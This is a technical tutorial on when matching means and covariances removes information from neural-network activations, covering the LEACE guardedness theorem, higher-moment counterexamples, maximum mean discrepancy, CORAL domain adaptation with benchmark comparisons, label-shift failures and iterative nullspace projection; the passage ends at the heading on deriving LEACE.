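# When Is Matching Low-Order Statistics Enough to Remove a Behaviour?

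## What equal means and covariances do and do not guarantee

Moment matching is a family of techniques for removing an unwanted distinction from data, or from the internal computations of a neural network, by making two groups agree in their averages. Researchers have used it to help an image classifier handle pictures from a new source, to keep gender out of a model that predicts professions from biographies, and to steer language models away from toxic text. The procedure is much the same in each field. Researchers compute each group's mean, and perhaps its covariance, then edit the vectors until these match. This takes little computation, and often a formula gives the edit directly.

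Two groups of vectors can share a mean and a covariance and still differ in almost every other way. Whether that matters depends on what happens to the vectors next. Much of this question has an exact answer, and most of the mathematics needs only averages, variances and one inequality.

### Activations, concepts and moments

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called an activation. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edited activations from language and vision models with between 768 and 5,376 coordinates. We can picture each activation as a point in space, so that the activations for many inputs form a cloud. A concept is a labelled property of the inputs, such as gender, toxicity or the domain an image comes from. Its labels divide the cloud into groups, which may overlap heavily.

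A moment is an average of products of coordinates. First moments are the averages of single coordinates, and together they make up the mean. Second moments are the averages of products of two coordinates, including squares. A covariance is a second moment minus the product of the two coordinates' means, and the covariance of a coordinate with itself is its variance. So two groups with equal means have equal covariances exactly when they have equal second moments. The mean and covariance are the low-order statistics of a group. Third moments are averages of products of three coordinates, and higher moments continue the pattern. The number of distinct moments grows quickly with the order. A vector with 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct second moments and about 76 million third moments, which partly explains why most methods stop at two.

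To check an edit, an auditor trains a probe: a classifier whose job is to recover the concept from the edited vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. A quadratic probe adds weighted squares and pairwise products, and a small neural network can compute more general functions still. Leakage is how far the probe exceeds what it could achieve with no information. With two groups of equal size, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a probe with 66% accuracy shows a leakage of 16 percentage points. (Usage varies here. Avitan and colleagues use "target leakage" for the probe's performance itself.)

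Low leakage alone is easy to achieve. Replacing every vector with zeros leaves nothing for a probe to recover, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) observe in *Representation Surgery*, but it also makes the vectors useless for every other purpose. Losing information that the edit should have kept is collateral damage. To limit it, the methods are designed to make the smallest edit that achieves low leakage.

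### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People may match moments to hide information, to change what a model outputs, or to make a change that survives further training. The theorems below concern hiding and mostly do not apply to the other two aims.

Hiding a concept means that anyone who trains a probe on the edited vectors fails to recover it. This is the natural aim for someone who gives the vectors to strangers.

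Making a linear probe fail does not guarantee the desired change in the model's output, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and were not trained to recover the concept from edited vectors. In Singh and colleagues' example, a model whose activations no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text may lose its ability to tell them apart, and could then produce toxic text more often than before. Equal means also do not determine where the common mean lies. An edit could shift the toxic group's activations to the non-toxic mean, or the non-toxic group's to the toxic mean. A linear probe fails equally in both cases, but the direction of the shift matters a great deal to anyone who wants polite text from the model.

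Further training changes the weights that produce the activations, so an edit fitted beforehand relies on out-of-date statistics. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which derived the smallest affine edit that equalises group means, left open whether a network in training could get around an equal-means constraint by encoding the concept in completely nonlinear ways.

### Equal means defeat linear probes

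Training a probe means minimising a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is given the true label. Most common losses are convex, meaning that the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and squared error are both convex in the scores that the probe assigns to the classes.

Vectors guard a concept against a class of probes if no probe in the class achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues define this as the vectors being among the worst possible for predicting the label, and prove that the two definitions are equivalent. An older definition, from Ravfogel and colleagues, measures how much a class of probes can reduce cross-entropy below that of the best constant guess, and agrees with the definition from Belrose and colleagues for that loss.

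The central result of *LEACE* is that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant under any convex loss.
- All groups have the same mean vector.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept label.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in each group.

The step from equal means to guardedness takes a few lines. Write X for the vector, Z for the label, E for the average, and η(x) = b + Wx for an arbitrary linear predictor with loss L. Take one group, z. Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex function, puts the average of the function at or above the function of the average:

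E( L(η(X), z) | Z = z ) ≥ L( E(η(X) | Z = z), z )

Because η is linear, its average output in the group is b + Wμ, where μ is the group's mean. We assumed μ is the same for all groups, so b + Wμ is a single constant. Averaging both sides over the groups gives the expected loss of η on the left and the expected loss of that constant on the right. Since η was arbitrary, no linear predictor does better than the best constant. The argument holds for any number of coordinates and for groups of any shape.

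The converse, that guardedness forces the means to be equal, needs further assumptions about the loss. Belrose and colleagues require its slopes to be bounded, and the slope with respect to a wrong class's score must never be zero or depend on which other class is correct. Cross-entropy meets these conditions. Logistic regression with two groups shows why the converse holds. Let p be the share of group 1. The best constant guess is p. With that guess and zero weights, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). If the means differ, this slope is not zero, and a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best linear predictor.

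Some common losses, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines, don't meet the condition. If 90% of the vectors belong to one group, the best linear predictor under hinge loss can be a constant even though the group means differ. A constant predictor from a support vector machine is therefore weaker evidence that the means are equal than one from logistic regression.

### A difference in spread

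Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed in two groups of equal size, with mean 0 in both but variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. Because the means are equal, a linear probe predicting the group from this coordinate can't achieve a lower expected convex loss, such as cross-entropy, than a constant prediction.

A probe can still tell the groups apart by their spread. The narrow group is denser near zero and the wide group is denser far from it, with the two density curves crossing where x² = (8/3) ln 2, or |x| ≈ 1.36. A rule that labels everything inside that range narrow and everything outside it wide is right about 66% of the time, since about 83% of the narrow group falls inside and about 50% of the wide group falls outside. No probe can do better, because this rule picks the likelier group at every value of x.

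"Linearly guarded" does not mean that every linear rule is at chance. A rule that uses only the right-hand threshold and calls a point wide if x exceeds 1.36 is linear, and it is right about 58% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover accuracy because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression fitted to these two distributions would give x a weight of zero and miss the threshold, but a direct search over thresholds would find it.

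*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. Suppose one group is always at 0, while the other is at 1 three quarters of the time and at −3 the rest. Both means are 0, yet the raw coordinate has an AUROC of 0.75. A logistic probe fitted to its optimum on the same data outputs a constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues note that this holds by construction, so it is not evidence about new data. In practice, the eraser equalises the means of the sample it was fitted on, and a fresh sample will have slightly different means.

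Equality over a whole population does not imply equality within its parts. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes edits that pass a linear test overall but leave high leakage when the probe is applied to one task class at a time. Linear steps are also no longer linear as a whole when there is a nonlinear step between them. Belrose and colleagues warn that the output probabilities of a multiclass logistic regression can leak the erased concept to a second classifier that takes them as input.

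### Higher moments and the parity example

A quadratic probe detects the difference in spread, since the average of x² is 1 in one group and 4 in the other. The natural fix is to equalise the second moments as well. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extended the linear theorem to second and higher moments. A polynomial predictor of degree N is a constant plus weighted products of up to N coordinates. If all groups have equal moments up to order N, no such predictor beats the best constant under a convex loss. The converse holds under the same conditions on the loss as before. Quirke and Belrose then trained image classifiers on data edited to equalise moments across groups.

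The proof is the earlier one applied to a longer vector, which lists the coordinates, then all products of two coordinates, and so on up to products of N. A polynomial of degree at most N in the old vector is a linear function of the new one, and the mean of the new vector is the list of moments up to order N. If the classes share these moments, Jensen's inequality applies as before. For N = 2, equal means and equal covariances ensure that no quadratic probe achieves a lower convex loss than a constant prediction.

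Equal means and covariances need not stop a cubic probe. Suppose triples of plus and minus ones are grouped by the product of their coordinates, which is a cubic function. The triples with product +1 are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), all equally likely. Flipping every sign gives the four triples with product −1. In both groups each coordinate is +1 half the time, so the means are zero. Every square is 1, and the product of any two different coordinates is +1 in two of the four triples and −1 in the other two, so it averages zero. Both groups therefore have the identity matrix as covariance, and no quadratic probe beats a constant.

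The product of the three coordinates, however, identifies the group every time, so adding one degree raises leakage from zero to the maximum of 50 points. Any two coordinates behave like independent fair coin flips in both groups, and only the combination of all three carries information about the group.

Matching more moments does not make the method safe for all data, whatever order we stop at. If we use n coordinates instead of three and again group the points by the product of their coordinates, the two groups agree in every moment up to order n − 1, but the product still separates them perfectly.

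### When two moments are enough

When both groups are Gaussian, matching their means and covariances is enough, and matching the means alone is enough if the covariances are already equal. A Gaussian distribution, in any number of dimensions, is completely determined by its mean and covariance, so once these agree, the groups have the same distribution and no probe can tell them apart. This is also why the formula for matching means and covariances in *Representation Surgery* coincides with the optimal transport map between two Gaussians, which turns one into the other with the least average squared movement.

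The condition must hold for each group separately and for all coordinates jointly. A bell-shaped histogram for each coordinate is not enough, and a group made of several clusters will usually fail it.

Two experiments by Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, illustrate how much difference can remain when the condition fails. They drew data from a mixture of Gaussians and fitted a single Gaussian to it by maximum likelihood, which matches the mean and covariance. The best possible classifier can still distinguish the data from samples of the fitted Gaussian with 65% accuracy. They also fitted a Gaussian to images of the handwritten digit one, and a neural network separated real images from generated ones every time. The second result is not very surprising, because many pixels in a real digit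 are exactly black and a Gaussian almost never produces exactly that value. The mean and covariance do not capture this kind of difference.

In the mixture experiment, the network that Bischoff and colleagues trained scored about 50% when it had too few samples or too few hidden units, as if the two distributions were the same. When a nonlinear probe finds no leakage, the probe may simply be too weak, so it is worth checking whether it had enough data and capacity.

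### Why only independence stops every probe

Some probe succeeds whenever the two groups' distributions differ at all. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) starts from a standard lemma that two distributions are the same if and only if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. So if the distributions differ, some function f has different averages in the two groups. By the converse of the linear theorem, a logistic regression on f(x) alone then predicts the group better than a constant does. The only vectors that guard a concept against every probe are therefore those statistically independent of the concept, meaning that their distribution is the same in each group.

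*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) defines perfect nonlinear guardedness as independence from the concept, with the added requirement that no other independent representation retains more information about the original. This requirement rules out replacing every vector with zeros. The paper's method meets the definition if it achieves exact independence and exact reconstruction of the input from the erased vector plus the label. The paper notes that training on a finite sample may not achieve both.

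Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Real activations are presumably not encrypted, so the conjecture is more a reason to doubt general guarantees than to doubt that an edit can work on a particular dataset.

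### Maximum mean discrepancy

Between matching two moments and matching whole distributions lies a scale, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a convenient way to measure positions on it. Gretton and colleagues define it as the largest difference in averages that any function from a chosen class can produce between two distributions p and q:

MMD(p, q) = the maximum over f of ( average of f under p − average of f under q )

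A small class of functions will miss differences, while too large a class will find spurious ones in any finite sample. The usual compromise starts from a list of features φ(x) and admits all weighted sums of them whose weights form a vector of length at most 1. The maximum then has a simple form, the distance between the average feature vectors of the two groups. Calculating it does not require writing the features down, only their inner products k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The function k is the kernel, and

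MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent draws from p, and y and y′ independent draws from q.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD measures. With the linear kernel, the feature vector is x itself and the MMD is the distance between the two means, which is zero for N(0,1) and N(0,4). Adding x² as a second feature, as Bischoff and colleagues do in their exposition, makes the kernel quadratic. The squared MMD is then the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the second moments, here 0 + (1 − 4)² = 9, so the MMD is 3.

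The quadratic kernel again gives zero for the parity triples. Gretton and colleagues mention a similar failure in one dimension, where a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a fourth-moment measure of how heavy the tails are. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a paper on simulating particle showers, notes that a polynomial kernel of degree four still misses differences that appear only beyond the fourth moment.

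With a characteristic kernel, by contrast, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), and the Laplace kernel are both characteristic. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The function that achieves the maximum mean discrepancy is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

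In the parity example, two triples that differ in m coordinates have kernel value rᵐ, where r = exp(−2/σ²). Two draws from the same group are identical a quarter of the time and otherwise differ in two coordinates. Draws from different groups differ in one coordinate three quarters of the time and otherwise in all three. The squared MMD is therefore (1 − r)³/2, which is positive for every kernel width σ.

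The squared MMD is above zero, but its size depends on the kernel width σ. It is about 0.32 for σ = 1 and about 0.0002 for σ = 5. With a few hundred vectors in each group, sampling noise would be much larger than the second value. A characteristic kernel's guarantee therefore applies to exact distributions, and a kernel with a badly chosen width can be nearly useless on a real sample. A common rule of thumb is to set σ to the median distance between data points.

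A characteristic kernel represents each distribution by a unique mean in its feature space, but linearly erasing a concept in that space does not generally make the features independent of the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why. Equalising the means stops linear probes in the feature space, but the edited features are now ordinary vectors, so an attacker can apply a nonlinear probe to them. Linear erasure would give independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

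## Aligning covariances between image domains: CORAL

A classifier trained on product photos from Amazon often does badly on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. The pictures differ in lighting, background and resolution, so the classifier's activations differ too. Labelling a few thousand webcam pictures would help, but it takes human work, while unlabelled pictures are easy to collect. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the researcher has labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain, and needs a classifier that works on both.

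CORrelation ALignment, or CORAL, transforms the source vectors so that they have roughly the target's covariance. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) introduced it with a four-line Matlab implementation. A later chapter, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), gives the intuition. If the target images come from Westerns, where most people wear hats, features that respond to heads and to hats will be correlated. If those features are uncorrelated in the source images, CORAL adds the correlation to the source vectors before the classifier is trained.

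### The transformation

The method has five steps:

1. Normalise every feature in each domain to mean 0 and variance 1. This already makes the two means equal.
2. Compute the covariance matrices C_S (source) and C_T (target), and add the identity matrix I to each.
3. Whiten the source, which means multiplying its vectors by the inverse square root of C_S + I. This removes most of the correlation between features.
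4. Recolour the result by multiplying it by the square root of C_T + I, which introduces the target's correlations.
5. Train an ordinary classifier on the transformed source vectors with their labels, and apply it to the target vectors.

CORAL adds the identity matrix to each covariance because a covariance estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse. One dataset in the 2015 paper has 795 source images with 4,096 features each, so the sample does not vary in thousands of directions. Sun and colleagues argue that whitening both domains instead of recolouring one fails because the two domains tend to vary along different directions.

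Suppose two normalised features, head and hat, have correlation −0.6 in the source and 0.6 in the target. Both covariance matrices have the same principal axes. Along the first axis the features rise together, and along the second one rises as the other falls. The source has variance 0.4 along the first axis and 1.6 along the second, and these values are swapped in the target.

Leave out the identity matrix for now. Whitening divides the source by √0.4 along the first axis and by √1.6 along the second, so that both variances become 1. Recolouring then multiplies by √1.6 and √0.4. The net effect is to double the first axis and halve the second:

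(head, hat) → (1.25 head + 0.75 hat, 0.75 head + 1.25 hat)

A source vector at (1, 1) moves to (2, 2), and one at (1, −1) moves to (0.5, −0.5). The new variances along these two directions are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 1.6 × ¼ = 0.4, which match the target's.

With the identity matrix added, the variances become 1.4 and 2.6 for the source, and 2.6 and 1.4 for the target. The stretching factors move closer to 1, at about 1.36 and 0.73, and the source correlation only moves from −0.6 to −0.07. So CORAL as published doesn't equalise the covariances here. It gets closer when variances are large. In one set of network features the largest variance was 354, and adding 1 to that makes almost no difference. Sun and colleagues also tried smaller multiples of the identity, including zero, and accuracy hardly changed, so apparently a rough match was good enough for their purpose.

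CORAL's map is also only one of many that produce the target covariance, since inserting any rotation between whitening and recolouring leaves the final covariance unchanged. The least-movement map in *Representation Surgery* is generally different from CORAL's, although the two coincide in this example.

### Deep CORAL

Linear CORAL takes the features as given. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the same idea into a training loss, so that the network learns features whose covariances agree. For a layer with d outputs the loss is

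L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the head-and-hat example the two off-diagonal entries each differ by 1.2, so the loss is 2 × 1.44 / 16 = 0.18. The network minimises

L = L_class + λ L_CORAL

where L_class is the classification loss on the labelled source images. Without it, the network could bring the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko chose the weight λ so that the two terms were roughly equal at the end of training. When they set λ to zero in their Amazon-to-webcam run, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times what it was with the CORAL loss.

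The loss does not constrain the means, because covariances do not depend on them, although *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), a review, credits Deep CORAL with making the means similar too. If the means differ, a linear probe could still tell the domains apart, by the linear theorem. Some later implementations, including those in the two large comparisons below, penalise differences in both the means and the covariances.

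### The original results

Sun and colleagues tested linear CORAL mainly on the Office dataset, whose three domains are Amazon, digital SLR and webcam photos of office objects such as keyboards. One version adds a fourth domain, Caltech256, and keeps ten object categories. CORAL raised average target accuracy on that version from 37.8% without adaptation to 46.7%, using hand-designed image features. The best competing method reached 45.9%. The largest gain was from SLR to webcam photos, where accuracy rose from 56% to 86%.

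CORAL helped less with features from AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. On the original 31 categories, with the network fine-tuned on the source domain, it raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 69.4%. In a separate test on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, CORAL raised the average from 76.7% to 78.0%.

A year later, Deep CORAL reached 72.1% on the 31-category benchmark, compared with 70.1% for the same network without adaptation. That unadapted network slightly outperformed the previous year's CORAL, so changing how the baseline was trained made more difference than either version of CORAL. This is a reason to look for comparisons in which one team tunes every method equally.

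### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made such a comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks on it. Their problem was harder than domain adaptation because the algorithms received no images from the target domain. CORAL could only align the training domains with one another, in the hope that this would also help on an unseen domain.

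CORAL scored 67.2% on average, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training on the pooled labelled images without alignment. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the training settings in two other ways, CORAL led by 0.1 and 0.2 points. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) nevertheless calls CORAL the best-performing method in DomainBed. It also reports that the published code and random seeds did not reproduce the published results, so its authors reran CORAL. With a lead this small, I wouldn't read much into the ranking.

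DomainBed might be an unfair test of CORAL, which was designed to use unlabelled target images that DomainBed doesn't provide. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) provided them in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. WILDS is a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, such as between hospitals or countries. The table shows performance on the new domains, where higher is better. DANN trains against a domain classifier.

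| Dataset | Task and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species, macro F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| FMoW | land use, worst-region accuracy | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 | tumour tissue, accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| PovertyMap | household wealth, worst-group correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecular activity, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
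| Amazon | review ratings, 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

CORAL did worse than ordinary training on all six datasets, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the individual gaps are within the noise, though. On Camelyon17, for example, results varied by about 7 points between runs of the same method. On iWildCam, the unlabelled photos came from extra cameras rather than the target ones.

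The unlabelled images did contain useful information. On Camelyon17, a method that first trained the network on them with a self-supervised task reached 91.4%. Sagawa and colleagues also checked their implementations on a standard benchmark, adapting from photographs to sketches, and found that the other methods beat ordinary training but CORAL did not.

CORAL remains popular in applied work, where labels are expensive and a short extra loss is easy to add. *Adaptive Virtual PIN-Button Recognition on Passive NFC Cards via Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses linear CORAL and Deep CORAL to recognise virtual button presses across different contactless cards and readers. *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) uses Deep CORAL to adapt a model across hospitals, with λ fixed at 10. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma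 spectroscopy* (2026) applies it to radiation spectra. The 2025 review of structural monitoring describes it as a widely used baseline.

This popularity is weak evidence that CORAL beats its alternatives. *CPDA* (2026), a time-series paper, reports results for 14 losses, including Deep CORAL. In one direction of transfer, all of them scored between 92.1% and 93.1%, with Deep CORAL at 92.3%. Scores for a single loss often varied between runs by about as much as that range.

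### Higher moments and adversarial classifiers

The natural extension of CORAL is to add third moments to the loss, but even the 31-output layer that Sun and Saenko aligned has 5,456 of them, which the network would have to estimate from batches of 128 images. Maximum mean discrepancy with a characteristic kernel is the usual way to include higher moments.

In practice the extra sensitivity has made little difference. In Sun and Saenko's comparison on the Office images, a method that matches only means scored 70.6%, one that uses maximum mean discrepancy with several kernels scored 71.3%, and Deep CORAL scored 72.1%. In DomainBed, maximum mean discrepancy averaged 66.8% against CORAL's 67.2%, and it came out ahead under the two other ways of choosing settings.

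One likely reason is that the last layer of these classifiers is linear. The score for each class is a weighted sum of features, so the features' mean and covariance determine the mean and variance of every score. A difference in third moments affects accuracy only if it moves feature vectors across a decision boundary, and many such differences won't.

Adversarial methods don't require choosing in advance which moments to match. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second classifier to tell source features from target features, and trains the feature extractor to make that classifier fail. If the domain classifier is nonlinear, it can detect differences that CORAL ignores. But it is trained alongside the rest of the network, so its feedback is limited by what it has learned so far. DANN averaged 66.4% accuracy in DomainBed. In WILDS it did better than CORAL on two datasets,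 worse on three and the same on one.

### Can a classifier still tell the domains apart?

CORAL is judged by the object classifier's accuracy on the target domain. It isn't meant to stop an adversary from working out whether a picture came from a webcam, so the domains can remain easy to distinguish as long as the classifier works on both.

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) trained domain classifiers on the features from seven algorithms, including a version of Deep CORAL that penalises differences in both means and covariances. They used linear domain classifiers, like the object classifiers, to measure only the domain information that the object classifiers could use.

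On coloured handwritten digits, all the algorithms, including ordinary training, made the training domains indistinguishable to a linear classifier, so this result can't be attributed to CORAL's penalty. Unseen domains mostly stayed distinguishable, and error on them was usually above 80%. On Camelyon17, the hospital images, the domain classifiers were about equally accurate for every algorithm, and their accuracy did not correlate with error on new hospitals.

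Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on general photographs and froze its features, so that the hospitals stayed easy to tell apart. A classifier trained on these features had 7.7% error on the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. This shows that a classifier can do well on a new domain even when its features reveal which domain an image came from. It isn't evidence that distinguishable domains are better, because the pretraining probably explains much of the gap.

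There seems to be no published experiment that trains a nonlinear domain classifier on CORAL-aligned features. The closest is in brain imaging. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* (Chen, Beer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a related method called CovBat, using 62 measurements of cortical thickness from each of 505 people, scanned at 64 sites. An older method, ComBat, aligns each measurement's mean and variance across sites. CovBat does the same, then brings the sites' covariances closer together.

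Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a nonlinear classifier, to detect whether a scan came from a Siemens machine. Its AUROC was 0.89 on the raw data, 0.66 after ComBat and 0.46 after CovBat, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC for detecting Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.74 to 0.79, so the adjustment didn't remove the medical signal. Second-order matching succeeded here against a nonlinear probe, but the probe had only about 250 scans to learn from and might have found more with a larger sample. In simulations with severe covariance differences between sites, CovBat left some of the site information.

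### When class proportions differ

The main objection to CORAL applies to any method that aligns domains as a whole. A domain's mean and covariance depend on its class proportions. If those proportions differ between domains, the statistics differ even when every class looks the same in both, and aligning them is harmful.

Suppose a single feature separates cats from dogs. In both domains, its value is normally distributed around −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with standard deviation 0.5. The source is half cats and half dogs, while the target is 90% cats. A classifier with its threshold at 0 is right about 97.7% of the time in either domain, so no adaptation is needed.

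Suppose we now normalise each domain separately, as in CORAL's first step. The source mean is 0, so its threshold stays at 0. The target mean is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so after normalising, a threshold of 0 corresponds to −0.8 on the original scale. About 34% of the cats lie above that value, so the classifier labels them as dogs and target accuracy falls to about 69%.

The damage here comes from matching the means, which the original Deep CORAL loss does not match. But the variances also differ, at 1.25 in the source and 0.61 in the target, so that loss is positive for features that were already right, and training would push the network to change them.

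Matching more moments makes the problem worse. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of each domain as dogs. Suppose dogs make up half the source images but only 10% of the target images. A classifier that is perfect on the source then labels half the target as dogs, so it gets at least 40% of the target wrong.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this:

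error_S + error_T ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound holds whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features. In the cat example, with perfectly aligned features, it gives a combined error of at least 7%. That is much weaker than the 40% bound from counting, but the theorem also covers features that are only partly aligned.

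Alignment can fail even when the class proportions are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the source is spread evenly between −1 and 0, with class 1 in the upper half, and the target is spread evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the lower half. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes the two distributions identical, with every moment equal, but it places each class in one domain on top of the opposite class in the other. Any classifier is then wrong about each point in exactly one of the domains, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

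Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three sets of digit images with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly at first, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. They did not test CORAL, but the decline is consistent with continued alignment mixing up the classes.

### Matching within classes

The usual fix is to align each class separately, cats with cats and dogs with dogs. In the example with 90% cats, each class already has the same mean and variance in both domains, so this method would leave the features unchanged. Galstyan and colleagues prove that if each class has the same feature distribution in every domain, a classifier that makes no errors on the training domains also makes none on new ones.

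Because the target has no labels, many methods use pseudo-labels, which are the current classifier's guesses about the target images (Zhang, 2021, *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*). This works if the guesses are mostly right to begin with. If the classifier mistakes a third of the target's cats for dogs, the method will align those cats with the source's dogs and may reinforce the error.

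A gentler alternative is to correct the class proportions before matching. Giving each source cat a weight of 1.8 and each source dog a weight of 0.2 makes the source 90% cats, and its overall mean and variance then equal the target's without any transformation. This requires only an estimate of the target's class proportions, not a label for every image. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) studies the underlying assumption that class proportions may change between domains while the features within each class keep the same distribution. The weights must be applied in the alignment term itself. *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)* (2026) transfers a detector of sticking valves from simulations to real plants. It weights the classes in its classification loss, which helps with rare classes in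 the source, but its covariance term still depends on the raw proportions.

Evidence that class-by-class matching helps in practice is mixed. DomainBed included a class-conditional version of DANN, which had true labels for every training domain and so avoided the pseudo-label problem. Its average accuracy was 66.1%, slightly below plain DANN. On the coloured digits, the one algorithm that succeeded on unseen domains used a kernel penalty on dependence between features and domain, which its designers had proposed as a within-class penalty. With a strong enough penalty, its error fell to 9%. The experimenters had given each digit a different colour in each domain, so only the digits' colours changed between domains, and the network could safely ignore colour.

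## Erasing a concept by equalising means: LEACE

Concept erasure, unlike domain adaptation, must make the probe fail, and it should preserve everything unrelated to the concept. By the theorem on equal means, an edit makes linear probes fail exactly when it gives every group the same mean. An earlier method pursued the same goal with a much longer procedure.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The idea is to train a linear probe for the concept, delete whatever it relied on, and repeat. With two groups, the probe's weights form a single vector w, and its score depends on x only through w·x. INLP removes that component:

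x → x − (w·x / w·w) w

The old probe now gives every vector the same score. A new probe, trained on the edited vectors, may still detect the concept along another direction, so INLP removes that direction too. INLP repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the larger group.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the difference between "he" and "she". A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly at first but scored only 49.3% after 35 rounds, though a small nonlinear network still scored 85.0%. After just ten rounds, the linear probe scored 54.4%. It scored 80.7% when ten hand-chosen directions, such as "woman" minus "man", were deleted instead.

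The drawback is that every round deletes a dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds for biographies represented by BERT, a 2018 language model whose vectors have 768 coordinates. They trained each probe on a single profession to hide gender within professions as well as overall, which presumably increased the number of rounds needed. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

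An example from an appendix to *LEACE* shows why one round is often not enough. Let x₁ and the label Z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + Z. Group +1 then consists of the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and group −1 of (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The best probe computes x₂ − x₁, which equals Z, so w = (−1, 1). Removing that direction moves every point onto the line x₁ = x₂. Group +1 is now at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and group −1 at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The means still differ, so INLP needs a second round, which maps every point to zero. This erases x₁ too, although x₁ contained no information about Z and a better method would have kept it.

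INLP's problem is its choice of direction, as Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved for least-squares probes in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the label, and Σ the covariance matrix of the coordinates. The best probe's weights are Σ⁻¹c, so INLP deletes that direction, but deleting c instead would erase the concept in one round. For classification, they proposed R-LACE, which optimises a projection and a linear probe against each other.

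With two groups, c points along the difference between their means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues deleted this difference in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). On the GloVe words, one such deletion reduced linear probes' ability to predict gender about as much as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. However, outliers can distort the means and therefore the direction.

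### Deriving LEACE

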